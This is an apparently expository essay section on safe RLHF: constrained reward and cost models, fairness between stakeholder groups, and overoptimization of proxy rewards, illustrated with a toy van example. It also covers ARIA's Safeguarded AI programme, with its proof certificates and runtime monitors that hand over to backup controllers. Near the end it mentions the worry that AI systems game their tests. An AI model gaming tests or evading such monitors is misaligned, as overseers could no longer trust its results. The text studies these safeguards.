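In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, trained a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second, and limited the expected cost. Training alternated between updating the language model and updating the multiplier λ, because they argue that a fixed ratio between the two goals can overemphasize one of them. From the second of three rounds on, people deliberately tried to provoke harmful responses to supply more prompts.

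The exact update matters. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for multimodal models, uses

log λ_new = log λ + α · λ · J

where α is a step size and J is a moving average of the cost. This keeps λ positive, but a small λ recovers slowly. If α = 0.1 and J stays at 1, λ needs about 1,000 updates to climb from 0.01 to 1, compared with about 90 from 0.1. A model that behaves well for a long time can thus lose its protection just before it starts to drift.

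A limit on the average cost also allows some harmful responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines a response as safe if its cost is at most 0. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, so they meet a limit of 0 even though one is unsafe.

Several later methods change the constraint or how it is enforced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet the limit, and replaces the limit with a high-confidence test. The test accounts for sampling error but still relies on the cost model's scores. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average, and SafeDPO solves the constrained problem by supervised learning. *Safe Inference-Time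 Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. The van example shows why this can work. If the operator maximizes V_N − 3 · max(0, 1/4 − V_S), each unit by which South falls short subtracts 3 from the objective and adds only 2 through North's gain, so the optimum is (1/2, 1/4). Any penalty above the multiplier, which is 2 here, is enough, but nobody knows the multiplier in advance, and a penalty of 1.9 would leave South with nothing.

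### Serving the worst-off group

RLHF usually pools everyone's comparisons into one reward, which can give minority groups too little weight. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) instead uses one reward model for each kind of preference and maximizes the lowest expected reward. *MPO* (2025) explains that this amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of the rewards under the least favourable weights. For the three van plans with β = 0.2, those weights are 0.24 on North and 0.76 on South, and both towns get 0.303.

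MaxMin-RLHF describes a small experiment that trained one language model for two groups, one that wanted positive responses and another that wanted short ones. The model satisfied both groups' preferences. A response can easily be both positive and short, so the experiment leaves open what happens when one group's gain is the other's loss.

The groups' rewards may also not be comparable. In the usual model of pairwise choice, a person's preference between two responses depends only on the difference in their rewards, so the comparisons do not fix a zero point for each group. A group that answers more consistently also appears to have larger differences in reward.

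As in the previous section, Nash welfare avoids both problems if the disagreement point comes from a fallback policy, here the original model. The original model's three equally likely plans give the towns (1/3, 1/6) on average. With that disagreement point and no KL penalty, the Nash solution is (1/2, 1/4).

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a convex formulation for a restricted model in which each person's utility is linear in a fixed list of features and the AI system chooses between two options at a time. A system's impact is the average, over the queries it will face, of (p − 1/2) times the feature difference between the two options, where p is the probability that the system chooses the first. Each person's welfare is then linear in the impact, just as V_i is linear in x.

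The possible impacts form a polytope, apart from boundary points that a model can only approach. Any choice probabilities produce an impact in this polytope, and each impact in its interior is produced by some model with one parameter per feature. Using such a small model therefore loses essentially no welfare. Limits on harm to individuals or groups are easy to add, and max-min is a special case.

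Reaching a corner of the polytope exactly requires infinitely large parameters. If the smallest non-zero difference in weighted utility between two options is m, scaling the parameters by ν limits the relative loss to 2e^(−νm). With m = 0.01, ν must be about 530 to bring this bound down to 1%.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider people who misreport their preferences. Under a utilitarian rule, someone who multiplies their reported utilities by ten gets ten times the weight. Following the preferences of one randomly chosen person removes the incentive to exaggerate, and a single parameter setting can match this lottery's expected impact, at least in the limit. For the van, the lottery between the towns gives (1/2, 1/4). The method depends on getting the features and the future queries right, which is much more demanding for a general chatbot than for kidney allocation, another of their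 test cases.

### What a neural network loses

For an ordinary language model, the objective is concave in the response distribution but not in the network's weights, so training may stop short of the optimum. The dual still gives an upper bound for every λ ≥ 0, namely

λτ + β · E_s[ log E_ref[ exp((r − λc)/β) ] ]

where E_s averages over prompts and E_ref over the original model's responses. Sampling from the original model can estimate the bound, but rare responses can dominate it. Suppose one response has probability 10^−9 and a combined score 3 higher than all the others. At β = 0.1 it contributes about 10,000 times as much to the inner average as all the rest together, and a sample of a million responses would almost certainly miss it.

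Developers can sample a trained model's outputs to check whether it stays within a limit on average cost, as they could for any policy, but in practice they cannot prove how much more helpful the model could have been within that limit.

### Optimizing the wrong reward

Reward and cost models only approximate what people want. Karwowski and colleagues studied agents that optimize such a proxy and attributed the resulting harm to the shape of the occupancy polytope.

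Suppose a day of service in South is really worth 3, but the operator's proxy values it at 1.8, and training starts from the van that tosses a coin every day. Steepest ascent first moves x straight in the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. When it hits the boundary of the polytope, it continues along the boundary in whatever direction still raises the proxy:

| Stage of training | (V_N, V_S) | Proxy total | True total |
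|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.375, 0.125) | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| Reaches the slanted edge | (0.427, 0.287) | 0.943 | 1.287 |
| Ends at the proxy's optimum | (1, 0) | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first stretch helps both totals. The second gains 0.057 on the proxy and loses 0.287 in truth.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from the angle between the two rewards, treated as vectors and projected onto the directions in which x can move. Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and φ the angle between the next training step and the proxy. The true reward can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, so training should stop there. In the van example θ is about 13° and the slanted edge makes an angle of about 87° with the proxy, so the rule stops training at the edge. (The printed pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem has it right.)

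The tests used random pairs of rewards in grid worlds, trees and random MDPs with up to 512 states. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy increased. That share depends on how the rewards were sampled, so it is not an estimate of how often real projects go wrong. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it reduced the reward by an average of between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. It gives no protection if the operator's estimate of θ is too low.

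Language models show the same pattern. According to Karwowski and colleagues, Gao and co-authors (2023) found that optimizing against a reward model first helps and then hurts, and that the decline is less steep when the reward model is larger or trained on more data. The KL penalty reduces the damage by limiting how far training goes. Constraints can also help if they measure the right thing. Guaranteeing South 1/4 would stop the van's slide at (1/2, 1/4), where the true total is 1.25.

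### What a certificate covers

The guaranteed-safe approach uses a world model, a specification and a verifier, and is meant to give stronger evidence of safety than training can. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lists its lead drafters as David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, who co-authored the proxy study. Dalrymple founded the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

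Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, argues that testing a model on a finite set of questions can reveal a problem but gives little confidence that none exists. He proposes that an AI system search for a controller and a proof that the probability of harm stays below a limit across a family of starting conditions. A small, formally verified program would then check the proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on funded projects describes such a proof certificate as showing that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification.

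A solved occupancy program fits this description for models small enough to write out:

| Claim | Does the certificate prove it? |
|---|---|
| No policy scores higher in the written model | Yes, through the dual values |
| The recovered policy keeps each promise, in expectation, in the written model | Yes, through the flow constraints |
| No policy can meet a given set of demands in the written model | Yes, through the weights and dual values |
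| The transition probabilities match the real roads | No |
| The rewards and welfare function reflect what the towns care about | No |
| Each single run treats both towns well | No, unless the specification covers realized outcomes |
| The deployed controller behaves like the recovered policy | No |

In the proxy example, a correct proof supports a poor decision. With South valued at 1.8, the dual values v(North) = 2 and v(South) = 3.6 satisfy every inequality and prove that no policy exceeds a proxy total of 1. "Always stay" reaches 1, so it is provably optimal for the proxy, although another policy has a true total of 1.5.

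Checking the arithmetic is the easy part, but solvers round their answers, and rounding can push a result below a promised minimum. Suppose South is promised 1/4. If the operator rounds the probability of staying in North from 2/3 to 0.6667, South gets 3333/13333, which is just under 1/4. If the operator rounds down to 0.6666, South gets 1667/6667, which is just over 1/4. A checker can catch such errors by converting the recovered policy's probabilities to fractions, solving the flow equations exactly and comparing whole numbers.

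The earlier proof of the Nash optimum can avoid logarithms too, since 2V_N + 4V_S ≤ 2 implies V_N · V_S ≤ 1/8 by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means.

Engineers could instead prove that the solver's code returns a correct answer for every input. Dalrymple prefers a certifying algorithm, which produces enough evidence with each answer for a very simple program to check it. The solver can then be fast, unverified code or even an AI system, because only the checker needs to be proved correct. The dual values of an occupancy program are evidence of this kind.

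### From the certified policy to the deployed one

Small errors add up over the horizon here too. If a neural network imitates the certified policy but chooses a wrong action one time in a thousand, a stakeholder whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 can lose up to 0.1 at γ = 0.99.

Dalrymple's programme thesis includes runtime verification as a way round this. Before each action, a monitor checks whether a proven backup controller could still recover afterwards. If it could not, the backup takes over. For the van, the backup is "go South and stay", and the monitor tracks how much South is still owed. After one day in North, that is the most the van can still deliver, so the backup takes over if the network tries to stay again. South gets at least 1/4 whatever the network does, as long as the moves succeed as the model assumes.

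Some specifications need a larger program. Dalrymple's example limits the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. The frequencies x of a single policy cannot express this limit, because it compares two courses of events under the same random events. The operator can use a joint state that combines the real system with a hypothetical copy in which the controller does nothing, but this squares the number of states.

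How "doing nothing" is defined affects fairness, as does the choice of a disagreement point. If doing nothing means leaving the van in North, and a day without service counts as harm, then every trip South harms North.

### Stakeholders in ARIA's programme

Dalrymple warned in 2024 that a method for certifying arbitrary specifications carries a substantial risk, because the specifications may not reflect everyone they affect. His plan included a "sociotechnical gate", in which stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risks, consider quantitative bargaining solutions and decide whether to deploy a system.

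ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) call for proposals offered £3.4 million for such work. One of its open problems was how to use multi-objective reinforcement learning to explore the trade-offs between stakeholders and find a policy that implements their bargain in a reasonable number of iterations. When the model is small enough to write out, a convex program over occupancy measures already does this. It remains open how to do it for large models and how to agree on the disagreement point and the rewards.

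One of the six teams ARIA chose, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, works on aggregating safety preferences, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the teams. The project supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a study of collective consent that cites the earlier work on aggregating policies by volume.

Dalrymple stopped an £18 million competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team for the wider programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general models were improving faster than he had expected, and that he thought they would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. Nora Ammann later succeeded him as programme director, and he became a technical adviser.

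In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that the money went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also writes that international agreement on the gatekeeper approach had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Bargaining remains on the agenda, now including cases where information about people's preferences is partial or uncertain.

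By late 2026 ARIA had dropped the planned second phase of physical applications, such as energy grids, and was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. ARIA also invited further proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team would attack the software, according to the programme's funding page. The programme ends in 2027.

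### Objections and replies

Dalrymple organized the original programme around three objections and planned a demonstration to answer each. The first was that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. The second was that an AI system trained to provably satisfy such a specification would not be competitive. The third was that even a competitive system would find no users, because companies would adopt mainstream AI instead.

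In the first demonstration, a team working on drug supply chains has made some progress, interviewing more than 80 professionals and building mathematical models of their processes. That is encouraging for a narrow field with clear quantities to measure, but it is little evidence about specifying safety for a general assistant. The second and third objections are mostly untested because ARIA cancelled the machine-learning competition and the second phase of physical applications that were meant to answer them. The cybersecurity projects may show that AI can produce proofs with little effort. They are a weaker test of stakeholder bargaining, because people disagree less about whether a firewall should keep intruders out than about which town should get the van.

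Another worry is that an AI system may game whatever test it faces. Dalrymple replies that a proof is much harder to game than a set of test cases, since it must cover every case. This answers the objection for the proof, but a mistake in the specification, like the van's 1.8, would still pass the checker. Ammann similarly argues that as AI systems do more of the proving, people's trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so they need tools to find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. She also considers it an open question how much the approach depends on the reliability and alignment of the AI systems that do the work.
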